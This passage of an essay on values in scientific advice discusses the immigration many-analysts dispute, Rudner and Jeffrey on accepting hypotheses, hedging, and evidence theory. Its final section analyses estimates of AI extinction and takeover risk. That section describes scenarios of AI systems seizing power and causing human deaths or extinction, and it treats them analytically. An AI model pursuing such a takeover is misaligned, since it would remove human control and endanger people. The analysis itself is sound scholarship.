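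In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one. They could measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the yearly inflow, and combine either with any of the six survey questions, which makes twelve versions of the hypothesis before anybody chooses a statistical method. Immigration might well reduce support for unemployment benefits without changing views on pensions, and then different answers would not be a sign of unreliable research. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) say they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

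As in the coal example, Engzell's point is that "support for social policies", like "safer", covers several outcomes, so a team that reports on one of them has answered only part of the question. But the organisers found that the design choices they could identify, including the measures used, accounted for only 2.6% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers' skills, experience and beliefs accounted for at most 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained.

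Researchers can disagree this much without political motives. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a similar project in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the data in the same way, and their conclusions varied too.

### Did the researchers' politics matter?

Before the immigration teams saw any results, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to classify the 71 teams as pro-immigration, moderate or anti-immigration. They put every estimate on a common scale, which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which support for a policy changes when immigration rises by one standard deviation.

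The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. These averages differ little, but 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for each team's size, experience and academic disciplines, the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration averages grew from 0.033 to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). A gap of 0.085 is the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the adjusted estimates.

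They traced most of the gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one score
- whether to count the immigrants living in a country or the yearly inflow
- whether the model allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to use every country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

These choices accounted for 68% of the gap. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the most positive.

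The 2022 study had found no such effect in the same data because, Borjas and Breznau explain, it compared teams while holding their design choices fixed. If politics affects results *through* those choices, this comparison hides the effect. A study of whether rich parents help their children earn more would likewise miss much of the effect if it compared only people who had been to the same schools.

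Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the original paper's numbers but reject its conclusion. They say that a coding error effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams whose results went against the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once they correct the error. The problem lies in the adjustment for disciplines. If a category contains only one team, the model attributes whatever is unusual about that team to its category, so the team's results cannot affect the estimate for politics. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes the critique at length, stresses that the effect appears only after this adjustment, and that the original paper never explains why disciplines would have hidden it. Auspurg and Brüderl also tried 84 versions of the analysis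 and found an effect distinguishable from zero in only three, the original and two close variants.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and see no reason to correct their conclusions. They had already acknowledged that only nine teams were anti-immigration, that political views were not randomly assigned, and that the effect could be anything from small to large. It remains plausible that researchers' politics affects their analytic choices, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The unadjusted gap is small, and the larger, adjusted gap depends on how a few teams were classified by discipline. The experiment does show fairly clearly that a different team could easily have reached a different answer.

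Borjas and Breznau's finding does not show that anyone cheated. They say they cannot tell whether researchers consciously or unconsciously moved towards models that suited them. One innocent explanation they suggest is that people stop looking once they have a result that makes a good story. If so, this is harder to prevent than an open preference for one conclusion. Douglas's rule against a direct role for values in judging evidence forbids both, but a team that stopped looking too soon could break the rule without noticing.

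### Whether more measures restore neutrality

Defenders of strict separation can accept most of this. Weber already accepted that researchers' values guide their choice of question, and nobody's values affect how many miners died in 1950. If a single endpoint or statistical model favours one side, researchers can report several so readers can see whether the answer changes. This is a good reply to the coal example, because MSHA publishes the numbers of deaths and miners for every year since 1900, and anyone who suspects that 1950 and 1970 were picked to suit a conclusion can try other years. It also works for the invented city, where each councillor can apply their own *k* to the two totals.

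Sorting outcomes so that readers can apply their own values works less well as the number of relevant distinctions grows. Suppose a report on a dangerous industry sorts deaths by whether the victim was young or old, died suddenly or slowly, had accepted the risk, had benefited from the industry, and was alone or one of many. These five distinctions produce 32 groups. Ten would produce 1,024, nearly four times the number of miners killed in 1970. Somebody has to decide which distinctions to keep, and readers cannot apply their values to information that the researchers never collected. Forecasters of AI risk similarly have to choose whether to count deaths, extinction or other outcomes.

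Reporting many statistical models creates a further problem, because people tend to treat the results as votes, even though many models that share a mistake are no better than one model that makes it. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 versions of their analysis and found a significant effect, by a fairly lenient standard, in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl found such an effect in 3 of their 84 versions, or about 4%. Each side could call its own result robust, since each had chosen which versions to include.

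Auspurg has argued that researchers should consider only a smaller set of "justified" models. In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answer that people disagree strongly about which models are justified. Referees could decide which ones are, and in the immigration experiment they rated the moderate teams' designs highest. But these designs tended to confirm a finding of no effect that every team had reproduced at the start, and Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the unconventional designs may be closer to the truth. In *How Robust are Robustness Checks*, Quesada Prallon (2026) offers a more formal tool for comparing regressions, a "robustness radius", but says that judging overall robustness still depends on the context.

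Combining the work of many teams helps cancel out individual quirks, but not the effect of a view most researchers share. According to an article in City Journal on the Borjas and Breznau study, half of the participating researchers wanted more relaxed immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. If their politics affected their choices, the average result would lean toward the majority's view.

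A report can be useful to both sides of a dispute without including everything, but it needs the measures that would change somebody's mind. For coal, that means at least deaths per ton and deaths per miner. The report can leave out whether victims were left-handed, because nobody would choose a different policy based on that. If every measure the parties care about supports the same conclusion, they can stop arguing about which to use. Otherwise, they can at least see what they are disagreeing about.

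This neutrality is more limited than the defenders promised, because it depends on who the parties are. A report that satisfies both mine owners and unions may still leave out people who live next to the mine. It can also leave out a policy. The National Academies note that comparisons of coal and nuclear power in the 1970s did not consider slowing the growth in demand for energy. An analyst could have accurately compared the two kinds of power station on deaths, life-years, cost and pollution without telling readers that the country might need fewer of both.

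## Whether reporting probabilities takes the values out

Even when everyone agrees on what to measure and how to word it, scientists still have to decide whether their evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion. Rudner thought this decision forces them to weigh the harm a mistake would do. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) proposed that scientists instead report how probable a hypothesis is on the current evidence and leave the decision to those who have to act on it, who would apply their own values. Defenders and critics of the value-free ideal disagree mainly about whether this can work. If it can, Rudner's argument affects only scientists who assert more than they need to.

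### One vaccine, for children and for monkeys

Jeffrey imagines a laboratory that tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. This gives some probability to the hypothesis that the whole batch is "free from active polio virus". Rudner would ask whether that probability is high enough to accept the hypothesis. But the hypothesis does not specify what the vaccine is for. A physician may want it for a child, and a vet for a pet monkey.

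Suppose a batch of vaccine has a 99% probability of being clean. If infecting a child is 9,999 times as bad as wasting a clean batch, the physician's threshold for using it is 99.99%. If infecting a monkey is only 9 times as bad, the vet's threshold is 90%. The vet should therefore use the vaccine and the physician should not. A scientist would mislead the physician by accepting the hypothesis that the batch is clean, or the vet by rejecting it. Jeffrey points out that adopting the strictest user's threshold doesn't help, because that threshold is too high for everybody with less at stake. If the scientist reports the 99% probability instead, both can decide correctly.

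This problem is easy to miss in Rudner's quality-control examples, because a factory inspector usually knows what will happen to the batch. It is worse for scientific laws, which people rely on in many different decisions. Jeffrey concluded that a scientist trying to do the most good would not accept hypotheses at all, since no single verdict on a hypothesis would suit every use of it.

Jeffrey admitted that this was an odd picture of science. Textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities attached. He also thought his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how probable a body of evidence makes a hypothesis, and would be hard to put into practice even with one.

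### Is a probability just another hypothesis?

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis is 99% probable has accepted the claim that its probability is 99%, and must have decided that the evidence for that claim was good enough. If she says instead that the 99% figure is 95% probable, the same objection applies to the 95%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and acknowledged that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

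The regress looks much less serious once we distinguish having a degree of belief from asserting one. Jeffrey discusses someone who would bet at odds of 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake is thick enough to skate on. She is 80% sure of the ice, and she can step onto it without ever considering the sentence "I am 80% sure". If being 80% sure required her to accept a further hypothesis about her own confidence, accepting a hypothesis outright should also require accepting a further one, and Rudner's scientists could never finish accepting anything. So the regress either fails as an account of what goes on in a scientist's head or counts equally against Rudner.

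Publishing a figure is different, because a scientist chooses to do it. If "99%" describes only her own state of mind, she can hardly be wrong, but the physician has little reason to care. If it describes what the evidence supports, she can be wrong, perhaps because she overlooked a flaw in the test. Douglas argues that scientists who report their uncertainty must still decide that the report is accurate enough. Her objection to Jeffrey requires only one such decision, not an infinite series.

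A mistaken probability does harm only when it puts somebody on the wrong side of their threshold. If the evidence really supported 97%, a report of 99% wouldn't change what the vet or the physician did. If it supported 85%, the same report would lead the vet to use vaccine he should have thrown away. The scientist doesn't know everybody's threshold, so Jeffrey's argument applies again, and there is no single amount of harm that results from getting the probability wrong. This makes it hard for her to weigh the consequences well, but she still has to decide when to stop checking.

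Defenders can partly answer this by pointing out that deciding to run more tests is a decision about what to investigate, where almost everyone allows values a role. A laboratory may test vaccines more thoroughly than ball bearings and still report honestly what each set of tests supports. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker asks whether scientists who have done their best to represent their uncertainty, including uncertainty about their own estimates, have any further duty to consider the consequences of error. The question is fair, but how much effort counts as their best surely depends on what is at stake.

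### Hedging until no reasonable doubt is left

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that advisers can avoid the problem by making weaker claims. They can give a range, say what is possible, or state a finding that holds *if* some assumption is true. He says critics like Rudner assume that advisers have to assert plain hypotheses, such as "dioxin causes cancer". Jeffrey's only hedge was a probability, which scientists may be unable to give.

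Critics can reply that a hedged claim may also be wrong. Betz agrees that some hedged claims carry a real risk of error but denies that all of them do. Officials rightly take for granted that coal burns, that plutonium is toxic and that Africa is larger than Australia. These statements could be false, but nobody needs to consider that when making policy. Betz proposes that advisers keep hedging until their findings are as secure as these. In the extreme case, they can admit that they don't know what a policy would do. He thinks a full statement of someone's ignorance must be well supported, since otherwise it would leave out some of that ignorance.

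In the dioxin study, scientists following this advice could report that between 18% and 54% of the rats on the middle dose had liver tumours, depending on who examined the slides, instead of choosing one count. They could also give results for both dose-response models, with and without a threshold. Betz cites guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, as an example of this approach. Under that guidance, authors should report a probability distribution where they have one, an order of magnitude where they know only that, and say so where a process is poorly understood.

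The range from the rat study is still less certain than "coal burns", because a fourth group of pathologists might have counted fewer tumours than any of the first three. A scientist could state only what each of the three groups reported. That is about as certain as anything in policy advice, but regulators wanted to know about the rats themselves, and ultimately about people.

The most common complaint against Betz is that advisers who reported only what was virtually certain would have too little to say. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, doubt that scientists can say much about climate change, new vaccines or child development with the confidence they have that coal burns. Scientists might have to forecast that the average surface temperature will change by somewhere between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. Betz can reply that if scientists know no more than that,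 a narrower range would mislead people. But scientists often have good though inconclusive evidence for something more informative, and officials would lose that information under Betz's approach.

Advisers therefore have to trade information against safety. Suppose a scientist's forecast of warming follows a bell curve with a mean of 3°C and a standard deviation of 1°C. She could report any of these ranges:

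| Chance that the range contains the true value | Range |
|---|---|
| 66% | 2.0°C to 4.0°C |
| 90% | 1.4°C to 4.6°C |
| 99% | 0.4°C to 5.6°C |

Printing the whole table lets officials choose which range to plan for, but she then has to vouch for the whole curve, including the extremes, where evidence is usually thinnest. Parker describes a prominent climate study whose report told users to rely on its distribution between the 10% and 90% levels but not outside them. Elsewhere the same report acknowledged leaving out some significant sources of uncertainty. Parker concludes that experts sometimes publish uncertainty estimates they are not willing to "fully own".

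Stephen John, who defended fixed standards for what scientists accept, objects to Betz's use of "beyond reasonable doubt". A jury can find somebody guilty beyond reasonable doubt without hedging the verdict, so hedging is not the only way to reach that standard. Somebody also has to decide how much doubt is reasonable, given how bad a mistake would be.

Betz's comparison with "coal burns" partly answers this objection. When a claim is secure enough to pass the threshold of everyone with a stake in it, differences in their values don't affect whether they should rely on it. But the required certainty rises with the stakes. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb needed to rule out a runaway chain reaction with far more confidence than is required of most benchmark facts. Hedging may not help in such cases because scientists can be uncertain even about what is possible, as the philosopher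 Daniel Steel points out.

### Putting a degree of belief into words

Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion by generalising his assumption about the form scientists must use to communicate their results. Advisers often cannot choose that form freely. The IPCC, for example, asks its authors to use a fixed vocabulary, which Parker reproduces. A claim is "likely" if its probability is at least 66%, "very likely" from 90% and "virtually certain" from 99%. "About as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%, and matching terms cover the unlikely end.

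A scientist's evidence might support a probability of 60–70% that droughts in some region will get worse, which fits neither "likely" nor "about as likely as not". If she writes "likely", farmers may pay for reservoirs they don't need, and if she chooses the weaker phrase, they may run out of water. With no further evidence to settle the choice, she has a reason to consider which mistake would be worse. The categories also overlap, so a scientist who is 95% sure could truthfully write "likely" or "very likely", and readers would probably take the two differently.

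Letting her write "60–70%" solves the problem for one scientist and one forecast. The same approach is harder for a panel of hundreds of scientists, who need readers to understand each word the same way throughout a long report. Steele also points to a difference between private and public decisions. A skater can act on her confidence in the ice without putting it into words or numbers, but an adviser has to express hers to other people.

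Coarse categories can also protect a report from its authors' values. Parker notes that a modest change in a model's results will often leave a claim in the same category. If the evidence supports 80% and a debatable choice moves the figure to 75% or 85%, the claim is still "likely". Near the 66% threshold, though, the same choice could change the category, and it would then matter more than if the report had given the number.

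### Values that earlier scientists built in

Eric Winsberg, in work partly with Justin Biddle, has a different argument against Jeffrey. It does not depend on what today's scientists want or on how they word their reports. Parker reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Scientists calculate probabilities of future climate change from the spread of results that current models produce.
2. That spread depends on past choices, such as which physical process to add to a model next and how to represent it.
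3. Evidence and theory often did not settle those choices, and social values did.
4. Scientists cannot now correct for the effects of those choices.
5. Therefore, the probabilities unavoidably reflect social values.

Climate modellers have to simplify, because computers are too slow to represent every cloud. They put more effort into predicting droughts and surface temperatures than the average height at which air pressure falls to 200 millibars, because droughts and temperatures matter more to people. The fourth step makes the argument new. Many people build a climate model over decades, and their choices interact in ways that no single scientist can untangle. A scientist therefore can't allow for those choices the way a doctor can allow for a test known to give too many false positives.

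Parker thinks the argument exaggerates the influence of values. Modellers may add a process because they already have the code or happen to employ an expert on it. Majszak (2025) similarly finds that climate scientists deal with some kinds of uncertainty through tacit knowledge and intuition, which are no less subjective than values. Experts can also widen their estimates to allow for faults in the models, even if they can't trace each fault to its source. In 2007 the IPCC judged it likely that warming would be between 40% below the models' average and 60% above it. For an average of 3°C, that is a range from 1.8°C to 4.8°C. This "likely" range was often wider than the 90% probability range from a single study.

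The third step also conflates two kinds of influence. If modellers work hardest on droughts because droughts ruin people, their drought forecasts should become more accurate, but not necessarily more alarming. This resembles choosing a research topic, which defenders of the value-free ideal don't object to. They would object if modellers chose a representation of clouds because it was less likely to understate the danger. Parker notes that Winsberg argued in 2010 that values tended to bias the estimates in particular ways, but that he didn't emphasise this in his 2012 version of the argument.

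### Where the scientist's job ends

Jeffrey still has defenders who think Rudner confused two jobs. Norton (2012), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, says Rudner uses "scientist" in a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, scientists investigate nature and report how the evidence bears on a hypothesis. In the broad sense, they also consider how their work affects other people. Most hypotheses have no visible human consequences, and physicists accepted that electrons have a spin of one half without weighing any such consequences. Norton asks whether Niels Bohr should have demanded more evidence for his 1913 model of the atom because the resulting physics would one day make nuclear bombs possible, which Bohr could not have known. Norton concludes that scientists make ethical judgements as members of society, not as scientists.

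This is a good objection to Rudner's claim about science in general, but it helps policy advisers less. Norton himself says that scientists act in the broad role when they warn the Manhattan Project's leaders about a dangerous test, or endorse a way of preparing a drug in a published manual. Advisers work in that role all the time. So Norton and Rudner can agree that advisers make ethical judgements, and disagree only about whether to call those judgements part of science. They also agree that values do not affect how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. But Jeffrey's argument also requires that advisers can pass on how strong the evidence is without making ethical judgements about how to report it.

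In a 2019 article on risk assessment, Brian MacGillivray defended something close to that claim. He argued that analysts can run several models, vary the uncertain assumptions and feed the results into a formal decision analysis, which states the values separately as utilities. In his view, analysts who do this largely avoid having to guess how likely their own errors are and what consequences those errors would have. He also asked what moral or political authority scientists have to rank social consequences.

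Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that formal methods leave choices open. Analysts must still decide which models to run, how many to include and which data to trust. They must also balance the aim of stating truths, which favors saying more and hedging less, against the aim of avoiding errors, which favors the opposite. Hicks, Magnus and Wright know of no formula for the right balance. On authority, they answer that the values need not be the scientists' own. Analysts can use values that the public has endorsed, for instance through a law requiring an agency to protect health.

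MacGillivray observes that regulators often have rules for what to assume when the evidence is unclear. Individual scientists then don't have to make that choice themselves, but Hicks and colleagues note that the rules work well only if whoever wrote them thought about the consequences of error. They compare this with medical research, where universities support scientists with training, guidelines and ethics boards instead of expecting each one to work out alone what informed consent means.

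MacGillivray has the stronger argument where varying the assumptions doesn't change the result, because nobody then needs a value to choose between them. Where it does change the result, his critics are right that choosing which variations to run can decide the answer, as it did in the dispute over the immigration study. But they go too far when they say that analysts who make any trade-off are appealing to values, or at least aligning themselves with some, because a choice can align with a value without appealing to it. Betz imagines a scientist who settles an arbitrary choice by rolling a die. The result may suit the chemical industry, but she has not made a judgement in its favour. A critic can still say that she *should* have considered who would be hurt, but this moral complaint doesn't prove that her method already relied on values.

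### A die with three hidden sides

Jeffrey's scientist gives the public a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) argues that a single number conceals how much of an estimate rests on ignorance. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Lohn recommends that experts also report two quantities from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics.

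Suppose you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. How confident should you be that the next roll will show a star?

- The *belief* is 1/6, because you know of one side with a star. It measures the evidence in favour.
- The *plausibility* is 4/6, because you can rule out only the two blank sides. It is what remains after you subtract the evidence against.
- A natural estimate of the *probability* is 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have a star.

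The gap between belief and plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die you haven't seen. If you looked at the other sides, all three numbers would be the same.

Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and

probability = C / (C + N)

Take two invented forecasters, Cleo and Dan, with a pair of triplets from the brief:

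| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Cleo | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dan | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Cleo and Dan both say "25%" when asked for a probability. Cleo thinks she has all the relevant information and that it counts three to one against a catastrophe. Dan has hardly any information, but the little he has also counts three to one against, so he gets the same 25% (0.001 divided by 0.004). A survey that collected only probabilities would not distinguish them. Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities can agree about part of the evidence. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, but the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. People with these two views would agree on how strong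 the case for catastrophe is, and should spend their time discussing the case against.

The formula leaves ignorance out, which in effect assumes that the unseen part of the die resembles the part you have seen. Someone else might split the ignorance equally between "star" and "no star". The probability of a star on the die would then be 5/12, or about 42%, and Dan's figure would rise from 25% to 49.9%, while Cleo's would not change. How to treat the unseen sides isn't obviously a moral question, but it can matter more than all of Dan's evidence.

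Combining experts' estimates adds more choices. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because neither has any evidence against a catastrophe. If the remainder is instead certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2%. Another, which treats disagreement between the experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts have had less practice at estimating belief and plausibility than probability.

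None of this removes the need for value judgements, but it can change who makes them. Suppose a ticket costs £1 and pays £4 if the die shows a star. The expected payout is 67p using belief, £1.33 using probability and £2.67 using plausibility. A player who refuses to count on unseen sides should keep the pound, while one who accepts the estimate of 1/3 should buy the ticket. The choice depends on how cautious the player wants to be about unseen sides, which the die does not determine.

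Jeffrey considered one rule for such situations, the statistician Abraham Wald's advice to choose the option whose largest possible risk is smallest. He thought it was too pessimistic as a general policy, because it treats nature as an opponent who knows what you fear most. But he conceded that extreme caution is sometimes wise, and that nobody had explained when. With Dan's triplet, a minister can see that nearly everything is unknown and decide how much caution that calls for. If Dan reports only 25%, he has already decided how to treat the unknown part, and the minister cannot tell that he has done so.

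Reporting all the numbers also matters because a campaigner could quote whichever one suited the cause. Dan's view supports both "the evidence for catastrophe is 0.1%" and "catastrophe is 99.7% plausible". Lohn acknowledges that high plausibility figures might lead to more aggressive policies. The brief recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

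### What hedging can achieve

Ward and Creel reject Betz's defence of the value-free ideal but still think, on political grounds, that scientists often ought to hedge. They argue that when a state forces people to do something, it should be able to justify this by standards those people share, and that hedging can keep a finding from depending on standards only some of them accept.

In their example, researchers find that a drug helps rodents with a version of Parkinson's disease. They disagree about whether "the drug slows the progression of Parkinson's disease", because some distrust inferences from animals to people and some think the effect is too small to count as slowing it. But they can all accept that the drug slows the disease in the rodents by 4–6 weeks, and that *if* people respond as rats do, the drug slows Parkinson's. These claims only have to rest on methods that both camps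 recognise, and don't have to be as certain as "coal burns".

Patients, however, want to know whether the drug will help people. Somebody has to judge whether rats are a good guide to that, and the researchers can judge it better than a minister can. If the researchers decline because they disagree, the minister may have to guess. More hedges can also make advice harder to follow. Ward and Creel cite the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who argues that advice tends to become less useful as it becomes more neutral, partly because removing the influence of values adds complexity.

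How well Jeffrey's proposal works therefore depends on the field. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that scientists can achieve his ideal where their methods add little uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and where neither they nor decision-makers are likely to misunderstand or manipulate what they report. A routine test of a vaccine batch could meet these conditions, but the chapter argues that climate science does not. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’*, takes a more moderate view than either Jeffrey or Rudner, arguing that scientists should minimise the influence of non-epistemic values when they accept or reject claims, without expecting to eliminate it. Hedging is a good way to reduce that influence, even where it cannot remove it entirely.

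Scientists make some choices before they have any probability to report. A talk at the AAP Conference (2026), a philosophy meeting in Australia, used IPCC reports to argue that scientists help decide which policies, possible states of the world and outcomes are worth considering. In Jeffrey's example, the physician and the vet had already asked whether the vaccine contained live polio virus. If it had contained some other contaminant that nobody had asked about, they could not have learned this from an accurate probability for polio.

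Scientists also have to choose which assumptions to mention. To arrive at its figure of 99%, the laboratory assumed that the sample was random, that the test detects every strain and that nobody mixed up the labels. A report can't list every assumption, so scientists include the ones that seem both doubtful and important. An assumption about a rare strain might be worth mentioning if the vaccine is for children but not if it is for monkeys.

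## What goes into an estimate of extinction risk from AI

Public estimates of the danger from AI are often vaguer than the laboratory's 99% in Jeffrey's vaccine example, which had an exact meaning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Nobel-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures don't show which of them is more worried about extinction, because things could go really badly without everyone dying. Time spans can also change when estimates are repeated. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade" above 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but then gave the deadline as 2030, which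 shortens ten years to about four.

The invented sentence about licensing is more specific, since it names extinction and a period of ten years. But someone had to choose that outcome, guess what governments would do during those years, and decide how much to trust arguments about something that has never happened.

### Extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans are left. In a takeover, AI systems seize power against the intentions of the people who built them, whether or not anyone dies. Permanent disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control of their future. "Existential catastrophe" is the widest term and the hardest to define. Some writers use "existential risk", or "x-risk", for extinction alone. Gowers (2026) does this when writing about AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Specialists usually also include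 some futures in which people survive.

The best-known definition of existential risk, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013), covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord, another philosopher, wrote in 2020 of "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bostrom's word "desirable" is explicitly evaluative. Ord's version needs a similar word, because humanity also has the potential for endless war, and nobody would call losing that potential a catastrophe.

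In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone. This definition leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship. It also needs the word "premature", because the universe will eventually become uninhabitable whatever anyone does. Some people doubt that even premature extinction would be very bad. Whether it would be depends partly on whether it matters that future people never exist, and on how much suffering counts against happiness.

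The definition she leans towards uses expected value. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

C has to destroy a large fraction α of what extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests α might be 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Two invented forecasters, Eva and Finn, agree on every empirical question. Both see a 5% chance of extinction by 2100, and a 20% chance that humans survive but permanently lose control to AI. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the future as it now stands is 100, Eva thinks a world of comfortable but powerless humans would be worth 60, and Finn thinks it would be worth 20. Let α be the share of value that must be lost for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. If α is 50%, Finn counts disempowerment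 and Eva doesn't, so he reports a risk of 25% and she reports 5%. A reader who saw only those totals would assume that they disagreed about AI. If α is 90%, both report 5%.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes this step a separate premise, that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He accepts the premise but admits that people can question it, for instance if they expect the AI systems to be conscious and to live well. He also stresses "unintentional", since he thinks sharing power with AI may be right if people choose it knowingly. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports, argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

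The definition of extinction depends less on values than those of other endpoints, but it still depends on them somewhat. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what we mean by humanity, and so what would count as its extinction, depends on what we value about humans. If everyone alive had chosen to become a digital copy, some people would say humanity had died out and others that it had continued in another form. This disagreement would hardly affect a forecast for the next ten years. A forecaster who wants an estimate that people with different values can share should therefore either forecast extinction or forecast takeover and disempowerment separately and let readers judge how bad each would be.

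### What people read into "disempowerment"

In a survey from February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The summit is a meeting for people who work on AI safety and other threats to humanity. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%.

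Several respondents explained how they interpreted the question. One would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind remained. Another counted only futures that preserve few or none of our values, and left out cases where people deliberately hand over to a successor species. A third put the probability of extinction below 10% and that of disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most of us have over our time even now.

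"Disempowerment" resembles a thick concept here. Two of these people would use it only for a loss of control that they consider bad, while the third would use it for any permanent loss of control. The median of 25% therefore combines answers to different questions, and anyone who reads it as a forecast of extinction will overstate what the respondents believe. The question also doesn't mention AI. One respondent thought extinction would most likely happen indirectly, for example through nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

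The sample also over-represents people who are worried about AI, because those who think the danger is tiny rarely choose to work on it or attend such a summit, as the organisers acknowledge. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their outlook and had given them memos promoting some of the views that appeared in the results. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Either way, the survey's median is not a good estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

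### From takeover to extinction

In an online discussion of the survey, one commenter put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. For what would follow, the commenter mostly agreed with Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill half of the people now alive, on average, and would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. Together these numbers give three different measures of the same danger:

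| Endpoint | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over within ten years | | 35% |
| Average share of people now alive who die because of it | 35% × 50% | 17.5% |
| AI takes over within ten years and humanity dies out as a result | 35% × 25% | about 9% |

The 9% covers a different period from the 10% in the licensing sentence. Greenblatt counts extinction at any time in the 300 years after a takeover that happens within ten years, so the last human could die in the 2330s. The chance of extinction *within* ten years must be lower, unless an AI that takes over always kills everyone immediately. The 9% also leaves out takeovers more than ten years from now.

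Most of Greenblatt's 25% comes from a 15% chance that AI systems expand their factories and power plants so fast that nobody can survive on Earth, and care too little about people to prevent it. The rest comes mainly from killing during the takeover and from AI systems that actively want people dead. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, considers either relatively few deaths or outright extinction more plausible than a middling death toll. Moral theory can't settle these disagreements, because they are about what AI systems would want and how hard people would fight.

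Greenblatt makes a value judgement when he discusses how much the 25% matters. He says that believing the figure is 10% or 90% instead probably shouldn't change what people do, because a takeover would make the future much worse even with survivors. This is reasonable for someone who cares most about the very long run. It would be odd for someone who cares mainly about people alive today to treat the difference as minor, because going from 10% to 90% raises the chance of takeover followed by extinction from 3.5% to 31.5%.

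### The policy inside the forecast

Forecasting AI risk also requires forecasting politics. Carlsmith describes how AI systems that stole money or seized infrastructure might provoke product recalls, new laws, treaties and even worldwide bans, which could be enough to avert catastrophe. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some of them doubted this would happen because they expected earlier warning events to lead to protective rules.

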